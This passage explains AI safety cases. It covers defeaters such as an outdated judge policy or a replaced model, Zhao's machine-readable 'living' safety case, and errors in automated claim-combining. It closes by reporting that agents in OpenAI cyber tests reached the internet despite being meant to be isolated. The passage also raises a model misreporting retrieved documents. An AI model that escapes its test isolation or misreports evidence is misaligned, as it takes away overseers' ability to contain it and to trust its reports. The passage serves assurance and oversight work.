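| The judge catches wrong refunds that the rules allow | The judge and the rules use the same outdated returns policy | Test cases labelled under the current policy |
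| The test results describe the agent in use | The supplier has replaced the model | A record of the model version, or new tests |

One defeater can undermine several claims, as the outdated policy would. Readers can miss this dependence when a case lists separate evidence for each layer, so the case should record which claims rely on the same source.

Written cases also go out of date. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a "living" safety case made of machine-readable claims. Each claim records a result, the method used to measure it and the conditions under which it holds. A digital fingerprint ties each claim to a particular model or dataset. Whenever developers change the system, software combines the claims and blocks the release if the combined claims break a safety policy. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype that checks a system that answers questions from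 retrieved documents.

Automated combining rules can still be wrong. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the pair gets the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, its score could be as low as 0.4. In another example, a system counts as "truthful" once its data have passed an accuracy check and its search step finds more than 90% of the relevant documents. The model could still misreport those documents, and the software would approve the release unless someone had added that possibility as a defeater.

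In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training. Such a case would need evidence about the safeguards used during training, since evidence from a product with different safeguards might not transfer. It would also need a rule for what happens when a defeater (a possible reason the argument fails) turns out to be true. By 26 May, an OpenAI team knew that agents in its cyber tests had reached the internet, which contradicted any claim that they were isolated. A safety case for those tests would have helped only if someone had then been obliged to stop testing.
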